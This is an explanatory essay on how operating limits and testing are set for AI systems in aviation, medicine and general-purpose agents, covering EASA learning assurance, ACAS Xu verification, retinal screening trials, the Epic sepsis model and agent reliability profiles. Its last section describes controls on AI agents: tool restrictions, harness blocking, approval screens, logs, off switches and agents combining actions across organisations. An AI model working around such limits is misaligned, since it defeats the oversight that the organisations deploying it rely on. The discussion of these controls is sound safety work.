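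Engineers were approving aircraft for limited conditions long before machine learning. A flight envelope specifies the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft must work properly, and pilots know that flying outside it is usually dangerous.

Testing alone cannot show that a system meets aviation's strictest safety requirements. For conventional software, the industry relies on a strict development process, usually without trying to calculate a failure rate. Engineers following this process can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. A learned model's behaviour comes from data, so the process cannot provide the same assurance for it.

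### From the planned operation to the data

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its addition to this process *learning assurance*. Its March 2024 concept paper starts with the whole operation and works down to the data. For a camera system that helps pilots find the runway, the steps would be roughly as follows.

1. **Concept of operations.** The developer describes who will use the system, for which tasks, and how it shares work with the pilots. The description includes situations in which the system performs badly.
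2. **Operational domain.** The developer states the conditions for the whole system, such as airports, weather and altitudes. One limit can depend on another.
3. **Operational design domain (ODD) of the learned component.** This adds conditions that affect the model itself, such as image brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. Its ranges are often narrower than the system's, because the model may perform well enough only in lighter rain, for example.
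4. **Data requirements.** The developer sets standards for the accuracy, labelling and origin of the data. In safety-related systems, the test data must have no items in common with the training data.
5. **Proof of coverage.** The developer shows that the data are *complete*, meaning that they reach every part of the component's limits, and *representative*, meaning that they follow the right distribution. Tests then check the model across those limits, at their edges and outside them.

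If the component's limits are narrower than the system's, something else has to handle conditions outside the component's limits but within the system's. EASA's guidance also covers only models that do not change after approval, which supports the third premise in the argument for reliance, that the system in use matches the one tested.

EASA also asks for a bound on how much worse the model could do in use than in training. One standard bound holds with probability 1 − δ:

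gap < √[(d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples, and d measures how complicated a pattern this type of model can fit. If d is 10,000 and n is a million, the bound at 95% confidence is 23 percentage points. With 100 million examples it is still about 3 points, which is useless for a system that must almost never fail. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks. Developers can get tighter bounds from a large separate test set, but they then need the number of tests described earlier.

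*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or processes for meeting them. In *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, Werner (2025) filled part of this gap with a table format based on the ISO driving taxonomy. Werner applied it to an open-source collision-avoidance system and found that it could meet most of the requirements considered.

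### The rules in 2026

In November 2025, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The specifications cover systems that assist people or share tasks with them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply this general framework to each area of aviation.

A draft third issue of the concept paper followed in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) says the draft adds systems that learn by trial and error, AI based on explicit rules and symbols, and advanced automation whose human user is remote or absent. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) still described both the specifications and the third issue as proposals.

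The industry is writing its own standard for developing aircraft systems with machine learning. The European body EUROCAE and SAE International are producing it together, as ED-324 and ARP6983 respectively. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The standard is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists 31 December 2026 as the target. Supporting documents, including one on use cases, are due in mid-2027.

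The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and treats frozen models separately from those that keep learning. It sets out principles and plans but no detailed method for getting a learned system approved.

### Inside, at the edge of and outside a flight envelope

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts the data that a machine-learning component may encounter into categories. Its example is a component for use during takeoff, at altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet and speeds from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 (0.4 times the local speed of sound). Engineers have too little data on takeoffs below sea level, so the model inside the component handles only altitudes of 0 feet and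 above.

| Category | Meaning for the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the limits | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | One condition is at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet |
| Corner case | Several conditions are at their limits | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet |
| Infeasible corner case | The limits meet at a point that does not occur in practice | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways |
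| Outlier | Outside the limits | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet |
| Inlier | A data error makes a point look normal | The same point, with the altitude wrongly scaled to 2,000 feet |
| Novelty | Inside the stated limits, but only because they omit a condition that matters | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air |

Outliers are the easiest problem to detect, because a monitor only has to compare two readings with their limits. The German Aerospace Center tried this kind of monitoring in the flight tests mentioned earlier. Outliers can also show that the limits are wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff, so engineers would have to exclude them or extend the limit to Mach 0.5.

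An inlier passes this check because the altitude reading is wrong. Engineers can look for such errors by comparing readings from independent sources.

Novelties are harder to detect. In the example, the limits omit air temperature, which changes the speed of sound and therefore the Mach number. The model responds as if the aircraft were at Mach 0.225, and a monitor that checks only altitude and Mach number detects no problem. Kaakai and colleagues note that if engineers knew how to detect such a case, they would have included the missing condition in the limits. Engineers can sometimes detect the problem afterward, if the model's output falls outside its permitted range. Otherwise they depend on having chosen the right conditions, even for something as familiar and measurable as a flight envelope.

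### Coverage of a collision-avoidance system

EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the space inside the limits into small boxes and counting the data points in each. The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of conditions. In April 2026, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, proposed a way to reduce it:

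1. Combine related conditions, such as the type and intensity of rain.
2. Work out how the remaining conditions depend on each other.
3. Remove combinations that are impossible or cannot matter for safety.
4. Divide each condition into ranges, with finer ranges where small differences matter more.
5. Check whether at least one test falls into each remaining box, and write new tests for the empty ones.

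One test of this approach used VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The test divided relative altitude into 100 ranges, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32, and the time until the aircraft are closest into 60. The system's previous instruction can take nine values. Together these make 55,296,000 combinations.

Most of the reduction came from simplifying the problem. The researchers assumed that the intruder flies level and ignored the previous instruction, which left 192,000 combinations. They then removed encounters in which the aircraft could not get dangerously close in the time left. With t seconds to go, the largest altitude difference that still matters, in feet, is

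min(1,500, 100 + 53.3t)

Here 100 feet is the threshold for a near collision, 53.3 feet per second is the fastest the aircraft can climb or descend, and 1,500 feet is the edge of the operating limits. At 10 seconds, altitude differences above about 633 feet are excluded. After the researchers also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, 76,416 combinations remained. Their 1.97 million rows of existing simulation data covered only 2,001 of these, or 2.6%. A large dataset can therefore cover little of the space, although these simulations were not designed for coverage.

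The altitude rule is justified because it holds whatever instruction the system gives the pilot. Excluding aircraft that are moving apart is harder to justify, because a faulty network could tell a descending aircraft to climb back towards an intruder above it, and the tests would miss this. Tests that ignore the previous instruction also miss faults in which the system switches between "climb" and "descend".

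Stefani and colleagues stress that one test in a box does not show that the system works there. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 for each box separately would take about 2.3 billion tests without a failure. That may be feasible for a small network in a fast simulation, but hardly with real aircraft.

The same simulations can also fill most of the boxes for a single condition and still be unrepresentative. In August, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, compared the data with a target distribution using the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*:

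D = Σ P ln(P/Q)

P is the share of cases that should fall in each range, and Q is the share that do. If two ranges should each contain half the cases but contain 90% and 10%, D is about 0.51. The researchers treat a D of 0.5 or more as a failure, though EASA sets no threshold. For relative altitude, the data covered about 90% of the ranges, but D was 1.04 because most of the data lay within 500 feet of the intruder's altitude. The same data scored "good" on a second measure, so the researchers require a condition to pass both measures.

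The target distribution came from expert judgement because the study had no representative records of real encounters. If real encounters also cluster within 500 feet, the error may be in the target rather than the data.

### A proof for every input in a region

Engineers can sometimes prove that a property of a small network holds for every input in a region, without sampling. The best-known case is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally looked up its instructions in a table of about two gigabytes, which was too large for some aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table. The system selects one network based on the previous instruction and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. That network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading and the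 two speeds. It then scores five possible instructions: turn weakly left, strongly left, weakly right or strongly right, or do nothing because the aircraft is "clear of conflict".

Katz and colleagues analysed these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). Each network contains 300 units that output max(0, x), which is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The network's formula is therefore simple once we know which units are positive. A toy network shows how this helps:

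f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

Suppose we want to prove that f(x) is never above 1 when x is between 0 and 10. The first unit always outputs x in this region, so only the second unit has two cases. If x is at most 1, f(x) = x, which is at most 1. If x is greater than 1, f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs in the region, so the claim is proved.

With 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as a major obstacle to such proofs. Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the property, and proves the property if it can rule out every such input. It splits a unit into two cases only when it has to, which allowed it to analyse networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

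One property concerned an intruder straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching at high speed. Reluplex proved that none of the 42 networks the property applied to would ever output "clear of conflict" in that situation. It found inputs that violated some other properties, and in a few cases it ran out of time.

A proof of this kind is much stronger than a clean test record because it leaves no untested inputs in the region. But it covers only the property that someone wrote down. Ruling out "clear of conflict" does not show that the chosen turn avoids a collision or that the sensors supply the right distance. Reluplex also uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so a very cautious assessor would want to check its calculations.

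Researchers have since verified properties of much larger networks, including image classifiers with millions of adjustable numbers. These properties are mostly local, such as a classifier giving the same answer when the pixels of one particular photograph change slightly. EASA's 2024 paper described formal methods as promising but apparently limited to local evaluations. In November 2026, *Conv-Reluplex* presented a framework for verifying convolutional networks, a type widely used on images. It still cites the ACAS Xu result as a sign that the technique "holds potential for verifying real-world DNNs" (deep neural networks).

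### Why cameras are harder

An ACAS Xu network takes five numbers as input, while a one-megapixel colour image contains three million. Faster computers and better algorithms may overcome the difference in size, but engineers also have to define the set of inputs that a proof should cover. For ACAS Xu, they can describe "an intruder straight ahead and approaching" by giving a range for each of the five numbers. No set of pixel ranges describes "a runway in daylight", because almost any pixel can be light or dark in some valid picture. Ranges wide enough to include every runway would also include pictures of almost anything else.

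Local proofs avoid this problem by starting from a real photograph. A proof that allows each pixel to change by one brightness level covers an enormous number of images, but they all look the same to a person, and the proof provides no assurance about a different airport. EASA also notes that nobody can list all the possible backgrounds in images, so camera systems have the problem of unnamed features described earlier.

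Camera systems therefore still depend on sampled tests, monitors and pilots. In the runway experiment described earlier, three simple monitors together missed about half of the model's errors. A trained crew can reduce the remaining risk. Suppose the camera system makes a dangerous error on one approach in 10,000, and the pilots fail to correct one in 1,000 of those errors. If these failures are independent, a dangerous error goes uncorrected on one approach in 10 million. But fog can affect both the camera and the pilots, so the failures may not be independent.

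## Medicine

Operating limits in medicine mostly concern who the patient is, who operates the device and what they do with the result. Medical researchers can often give hundreds of patients both the new test and a more accurate one on the same day and compare the results, which is an advantage over engineers who test cars and aircraft.

### Intended use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a device for an *intended use*, which covers its purpose and patients, and often the setting and equipment. One example is IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. In 2018 it became the first AI system that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image.

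The maker now sells the program as LumineticsCore. Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* lists its current limits, which fall to different people to check.

| Limit | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or over, with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | Clinic staff, from medical records |
| No blurred vision, floaters or vision loss that glasses cannot correct | The patient, if staff ask |
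| Not pregnant; no earlier retinal surgery, laser treatment or eye injections | The patient and clinic staff |
| Photographs from one camera model, the Topcon NW400 | Clinic staff |
| Sharp, well-lit photographs of the right parts of the retina | The program |

Suppose a clinic tests a patient who has had floaters for a month. If the photographs are clear, the program will give a result, and a negative one could delay the specialist examination the patient needs. The program also does not screen for glaucoma, which is more common in people with diabetes.

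### The IDx-DR trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind the authorisation. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices in the United States. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye before took the pictures for the software after four hours of training. At the same visit, a certified photographer took wider, three-dimensional photographs and a scan of the retina's thickness. Three expert readers graded these photographs, and their majority vote counted as the correct answer. The maker, IDx, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to it until the trial ended.

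| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: people with the disease whom the program detected | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 85% |
| Specificity: people without it whom the program cleared | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 82.5% |
| People whose photographs the program could read | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% | None stated |

The trial supports a claim that the program detects at least about 82% of cases, the lower end of the confidence interval for its sensitivity. This is below the 85% target, but the formal statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. The program missed 25 of the 198 people with the disease. It caught all 16 who had the most advanced form, but missed 3 of the 19 whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina. In earlier studies, eye doctors who examined patients with a hand-held lens or similar instrument found between 33% and 73% of cases,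 measured against the same grading standard.

An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues give several likely reasons for the drop to 87%. Beginners took the new photographs, the experts could see more than twice as much of the retina as the program could, and the laboratory dataset was probably less representative of ordinary patients. A developer relying on the laboratory figure would have expected the program to miss 3% of cases, but it missed about 13%.

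The trial's mix of patients also differed from that in ordinary practice. Partway through, the researchers sought out people with high blood sugar to find enough cases. Of the 500 analysed patients recruited without this step, 97 (19%) had the disease. At that rate, about 31% of the program's positive results would be false alarms. Patients with false alarms would visit an eye specialist, who would find that they needed no treatment.

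### When the program declines to answer

IDx-DR monitors its input with a separate algorithm that checks whether each photograph shows the right area and has adequate focus, colour and exposure. If the photographs fail, the operator retakes them up to three times. If they still fail, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and makes up to three more attempts. The program reports "insufficient quality" and gives no diagnosis if those attempts also fail.

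About 24% of patients needed the drops. After every attempt, 33 of the 852 patients with an expert grade still had no result. Ten of those 33 had the disease, and they would go home undiagnosed if the clinic treated "no result" as a negative result. The maker tells clinics to retest such patients immediately or refer them to an eye specialist. The program itself detected 173 of the 208 people with the disease, or 83%. If the clinic also refers everyone without a result, 183 of the 208 reach a specialist, or 88%.

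The monitor checks only the photograph, so it does not protect patients who fall outside the intended use, such as the patient with floaters.

### Later retinal tests

The FDA has since cleared several similar programs, each for use with particular cameras.

| Program | Cameras | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| EyeArt | Two Canon models at first; a later clearance also lists the Topcon NW400 | Report in under 60 seconds |
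| AEYE-DS | Handheld Optomed Aurora, as well as a tabletop camera | Sensitivity 92–93%, specificity 89–94%, results for over 99% of patients |
| iPredict-DR | iCare DRSplus | Cleared for primary care |

EyeArt was the second program of this kind, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Autonomous diabetic retinopathy screening system*. The longer camera list comes from an FDA form. Retinal Physician's *FDA clears AI device for portable diabetic retinopathy screening* gives the AEYE-DS figures, which come from two trials. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with more than 1,200 patients in total. Most of its authors work for the maker. Nordic Life Science's *Revenio's iCare DRSplus powers first FDA-cleared AI screening tool for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) reported the iPredict-DR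 clearance in August.

AEYE-DS has a higher reported sensitivity than IDx-DR, but the trials used different patients and cameras. The same program would have a higher measured sensitivity in a trial with more advanced cases, because advanced disease is easier to detect.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which makes medical records software, offers hospitals a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high.

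*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUROC for distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

At the alert threshold studied, the sepsis model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only 843 (12%) involved sepsis. Many of the correct alerts added little because doctors had already started treatment. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

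*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUROC in outside studies of the first version of Epic's sepsis model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. Some hospitals could therefore match Epic's own figures, but those figures were a poor guide to how the model would perform at another hospital. Part of the variation may come from how researchers measure performance. Many studies judge the model by its highest score during a patient's stay, which may come after doctors have recognised the sepsis.

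Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same fixed formula at every hospital, whereas the second trains on each hospital's records. The second version also uses an international definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026, tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92.

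That looks like a large improvement, though the old and new figures come from different studies. The model still produced many alerts, most of them false. A good AUROC does not prevent this when few patients have the condition. The study recommends that each hospital test the model locally and silence some alerts.

The second version is trained locally, so the model differs from one hospital to another. The results from four health systems are therefore evidence about Epic's training method, but a fifth hospital still does not know how well its own model works.

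### Is a prediction model ever validated?

The sepsis results are consistent with what Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023). They say a model's performance varies because patients differ between places, measurements differ between hospitals with different equipment and ways of recording things, and both change over time. They conclude that no prediction model is ever "truly validated", but they still want many more validation studies, together with monitoring and updates after a hospital adopts a model.

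*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, from a 2024 series in the medical journal *BMJ*, warns that people may take "validated" to mean approved for use in patients. But many models have performed badly when researchers validated them.

In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) object to testing a model on whatever dataset is convenient. Targeted validation means estimating how well a model works in its intended population and setting. A test in a university hospital is targeted if the model is meant for that hospital, but reveals much less if the model is meant for a rural clinic. On this view, a model needs separate evidence for each intended setting. But if the developer's own data came from the intended population, a careful test on those data may be enough, and a study at another hospital adds little.

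The two positions are mostly compatible. Targeted validation deals with the first two of Van Calster's reasons because it uses the right patients and the right measurements. It cannot deal with the third, so every targeted result gradually goes out of date. The remaining dispute is over how narrow the target has to be. If every hospital is its own population, a model sold to hundreds of hospitals needs a separate study at each one.

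Small hospitals would find it hard to run their own tests. The IDx-DR trial was designed to include 149 people with the disease. To find that many, a practice where 19% of patients have it would need to test about 770 people, with a certified photographer and expert readers for all of them. For sepsis, a hospital with 2,000 stays a year and sepsis in 7% of them would see 140 cases. If the model caught a third of these, a year of data would put its sensitivity between about 25% and 41%. That range is narrow enough to show that a model is poor, but too wide to detect a drop of a few percentage points. Health systems commonly adopt sepsis models without any test of their own, according to the 2026 study.

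Similar hospitals could pool their data. This saves money but again assumes that the hospitals are alike, and even the four health systems in the 2026 study differed considerably. A small hospital could also do a cheaper check by running the model for a month without showing staff the alerts, then counting them. With about 167 stays in the month, an alert rate of 18% would produce around 30 alerts. If the vendor had promised 5%, or about eight alerts, the hospital would know that something was wrong before any patient was affected. A normal count would be much weaker evidence that the model was working, because it could be alerting on the wrong patients.

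### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial provides stronger evidence. In Sweden's national breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard method or to one that used a commercial AI system. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the women were aged 40 to 74, and the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate* reports that the AI also highlighted suspicious areas.

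Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main measure was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
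| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) accurately reports the main result, that the AI method was not appreciably worse than double reading. Headlines about a 12% reduction in interval cancers overstate this result. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. With numbers this small, the true effect could be anything from about 35% fewer to 18% more.

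The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do and that screening with AI found 29% more cancers. The sensitivities and interval cancers imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. That is 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Many of the other additional cancers may have been slow-growing ones that the next screening would have caught, or that would never have caused harm.

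At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so the results do not show that the AI could clear women by itself. The trial also took place in a programme where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the United States, usually only one does, so the AI would not replace a second reader there, and the trial did not compare one radiologist using the AI with one working without it. Radiologists' habits may also change after years of using the system. For example, they may come to rely too heavily on its output, which is called automation bias.

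### Microsoft's simulated patients

Microsoft's MAI-DxO attempts a much broader task. While most medical AI receives all the information about a case at once, MAI-DxO starts with little information, asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive (Lapid, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*). An "orchestrator" coordinates a simulated panel of clinical experts that chooses each step.

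EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports on a study published in *Science* in October 2026. On 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, Microsoft's system found the right diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians did so 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. A cheaper version, which ordered tests more sparingly, scored 81% on the difficult cases.

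These are very large differences, and the emergency cases show that the advantage is not confined to medical curiosities. But the conditions were specific:

- The patients were simulated, and the system received clear answers to its questions.
- The comparison was with individual general physicians, not with specialists or teams.
- The score counted correct diagnoses. It did not measure treatment or what happened to patients.

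The journal cases are also an unrepresentative sample of illness, because doctors publish cases that puzzled them. A set of symptoms that indicates a rare disease in half of published cases may indicate it in only one in a thousand ordinary patients. In a clinic, the system would have to adjust for this to avoid ordering many unnecessary tests. The score also counts all errors equally. On the difficult cases, 17% is about 52 wrong answers, and one that delays treatment for a heart attack is much more serious than one that delays treatment for a rash.

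The next step is a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Real patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. Lapid reports that the study will test *triage*, deciding how urgently people in an emergency waiting room need care. Triage is a different task from diagnosis, so even very strong diagnostic scores are only indirect evidence of how well the system would do it.

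### Approving changes in advance

Once the FDA has cleared a device, its maker normally needs a new application for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's summary, shows that the 2018 authorisation required IDx to define in advance how large a change would trigger a new application.

A later application shows that a change can be hard to judge. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, sensitivity rose from 87.37% in version 2.0 to 87.69% in version 2.3, and specificity rose from 89.53% to 90.07%. But the share of patients who received a result fell from 96.35% to 95.18%. The old sensitivity matches the 173 of 198 cases detected in the original trial, and the new one fits 171 of 195. The new version apparently detected two fewer cases, and its sensitivity rose because it gave no result for three more people with the disease.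 This is acceptable if clinics refer those people, but sensitivity alone would make the change look like a simple improvement.

Since December 2024, when the FDA issued its final guidance on the subject, makers of AI devices have had detailed advice on an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*. Ropes & Gray's *FDA finalizes guidance on predetermined change control plans* (2024) explains that the FDA reviews such a plan as part of the original application. The maker can then carry out the changes it describes without applying again. The current version of the guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan contain three parts:

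1. a description of the planned changes;
2. the methods for developing, testing and releasing them;
3. an assessment of their likely effects.

For example, the maker of a retinal test might plan to add new cameras. The plan could require the maker to test each camera on 800 patients and to release the update only if sensitivity, specificity and the share of readable photographs all stay above fixed minimums. Otherwise, the old version stays in use. Changes generally have to stay within the device's intended use, so a plan for a diabetic retinopathy test would not let the maker add glaucoma detection.

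This is more flexible than European aviation guidance, which covers only models that stay fixed after approval. The third premise, that the system in use matches the one tested, therefore depends on the quality of the plan. A weak plan could allow a device to get worse in small steps. If it allows each update to be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, ten updates could lower a test's sensitivity from 87% to 77%. Comparing every update with the original standard prevents this.

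Repeated attempts are another weakness. If a test has a 5% chance of passing a version that is too weak, and the maker tries 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%, assuming the results are independent. A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require new patients for the final test.

Generative devices, which write free text instead of choosing from a few fixed results, go through the same review routes as other AI devices, and the guidance on change plans applies to all of them. The FDA's advisory committee on digital health discussed generative devices in November 2024 and AI for mental health in November 2025. Existing requirements are difficult to apply to generative devices because they depend on a short list of possible outputs. For retinal tests, the FDA requires accuracy figures with confidence intervals for each result the device can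 give. IDx-DR has only three possible results, whereas a chatbot's possible answers don't form a short list.

A narrow intended use makes testing more manageable. If a program only drafts reports on chest scans, testers can list the findings that matter, then count how often a draft omits or invents one. Plans for future changes to a device are harder to apply if the maker builds it on another company's language model, because the maker cannot plan for changes it does not control. It would need a fixed version of the model, or new tests whenever the supplier replaced it.

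## General-purpose models and AI agents

A retinal test is designed for one task, but a large language model can summarise contracts, write software and answer questions about medication, and its maker usually sells it for all of these uses and many more. Such a model has no natural operating limits. The maker does not know which tasks customers will give it or how often, so testers have no operational profile to sample from. A model may also be excellent with contracts and poor with drug doses, and the input format does not distinguish these requests because both are ordinary text.

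### An ODD for a general-purpose model

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed giving general-purpose models an operational design domain (ODD) with five categories. Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model, much as aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements.

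| Category | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use | Health, law, finance |
| Users and agents | The people involved, including those whose data the system uses | End users, data labellers, human supervisors |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm could arise | Training data, source code, interface |
| Protected characteristics | Groups that the system could treat worse | Age, race, disability |
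| Assets | What the organisation could lose | Data, money, computing power |

Assessors choose an application, work through the other categories and write down each hazard they find. They score each hazard by severity and likelihood, then add safeguards and rescore it until no unacceptable risk remains. One of Khlaaf's examples is a program that classifies skin cancer. The application is health, the vector is the training data and the protected characteristic is race. The hazard is that the data include too few people with darker skin, so the program may miss their cancers.

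Khlaaf lists 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset. Together these make 133 combinations for a single application, and users and vectors multiply that number. Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of each hazard, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

This kind of ODD is more useful for finding hazards than for detecting when a system has left it. A rain gauge can detect when rain puts a car outside its limits, but no instrument can detect when a conversation about tiredness has become a request for a diagnosis. Engineers could use another language model to try to detect this, but they would have to test that model too.

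### From limiting conditions to limiting actions

An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal by repeatedly planning a step, acting through software tools and observing the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model acts only indirectly, through surrounding software called the *harness*, which turns its output into actions.

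Developers can also limit the tools an agent can use. A bank cannot list every request that its agent might receive, but if it leaves out the tool that sends money, the agent cannot make a payment, whatever the request.

Limits on actions also make the fourth premise in the argument for reliance easier to satisfy. A car whose limits exclude snow needs a monitor to detect snow and a fallback to deal with it, but if an agent's limits exclude payments, the harness can block a payment before it happens. The fallback is often to do nothing and notify someone.

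Limiting an agent to a list of approved tools works well only if the tools are narrow. A tool that runs any command on a computer is a single entry on the list, but it lets the agent delete files, send messages and install software. An agent can also do harm with permitted actions. For example, an agent that is only allowed to recommend whether to grant a loan can still make the wrong recommendation.

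Several agents together may be able to do what none of them can do alone. For example, one might retrieve customer data, a second prepare a transaction and a third submit it. Reid and colleagues warn that when the agents belong to different organisations, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can address.

### A profile for a loan agent

The most detailed proposal for writing down such limits comes from finance. The working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, September 2026) describes a standard document for each agent that a bank deploys. Hsu is a former head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, and now works with MLCommons, a non-profit that is sponsoring the proposal.

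A profile states that an agent works reliably within a boundary, which they write as

S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the autonomy tier, O the operational design domain, A⁺ and A⁻ the permitted and prohibited actions, and C the controls around the agent. The profile adds the evidence, the minimum standards, the claim's validity period, and the identities of the issuer and the system.

There are five autonomy tiers. At T0, the agent only reads or suggests. At T1, it carries out single actions on request. At T2, it works through several steps, but a person approves every important action. At T3, it handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain. At T4, it acts without approval, software blocks anything outside its limits, and the system has to reach a safe state by itself.

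An agent's actions fall into 12 classes, from reading data to creating other agents, ordered mainly by how hard the actions are to undo. The order matters most for actions that nobody can reverse, such as releasing a payment or, for a military agent, firing a weapon.

Hsu and colleagues mention a loan agent as an example of T2 but do not write a profile for it. An invented profile might look like this.

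| Part of the profile | Entry for the loan agent |
|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | T2: a loan officer approves each change to the bank's records |
| Domain | Personal loans of up to $25,000 for existing adult customers in one US state |
| Permitted actions | Read credit and income records, calculate affordability, draft the application, recommend a next step, enter approved data |
| Prohibited actions | Grant or refuse a loan, contact the applicant, move money, change access rights, create other agents |
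| Controls | Access to the open case only; an approval screen showing the exact record to be changed; a log of every tool call; a tested off switch |
| Minimum standards | No attempt at a prohibited action and no invented income figure in any test; hands at least 99% of cases outside its domain to a person |
| Valid for | One month |
| Becomes invalid if | The model, tools or access rights change, a control is missing, or the bank adds another type of loan |

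Testers can check whether each of these entries is true. The domain entry is false if the agent keeps processing a business loan. The list of prohibited actions is false if the agent's login allows payments, even if the bank's policy document forbids them. To support the 99% standard, the bank would need to test about 300 cases from outside the domain, and the agent would have to hand over every one.

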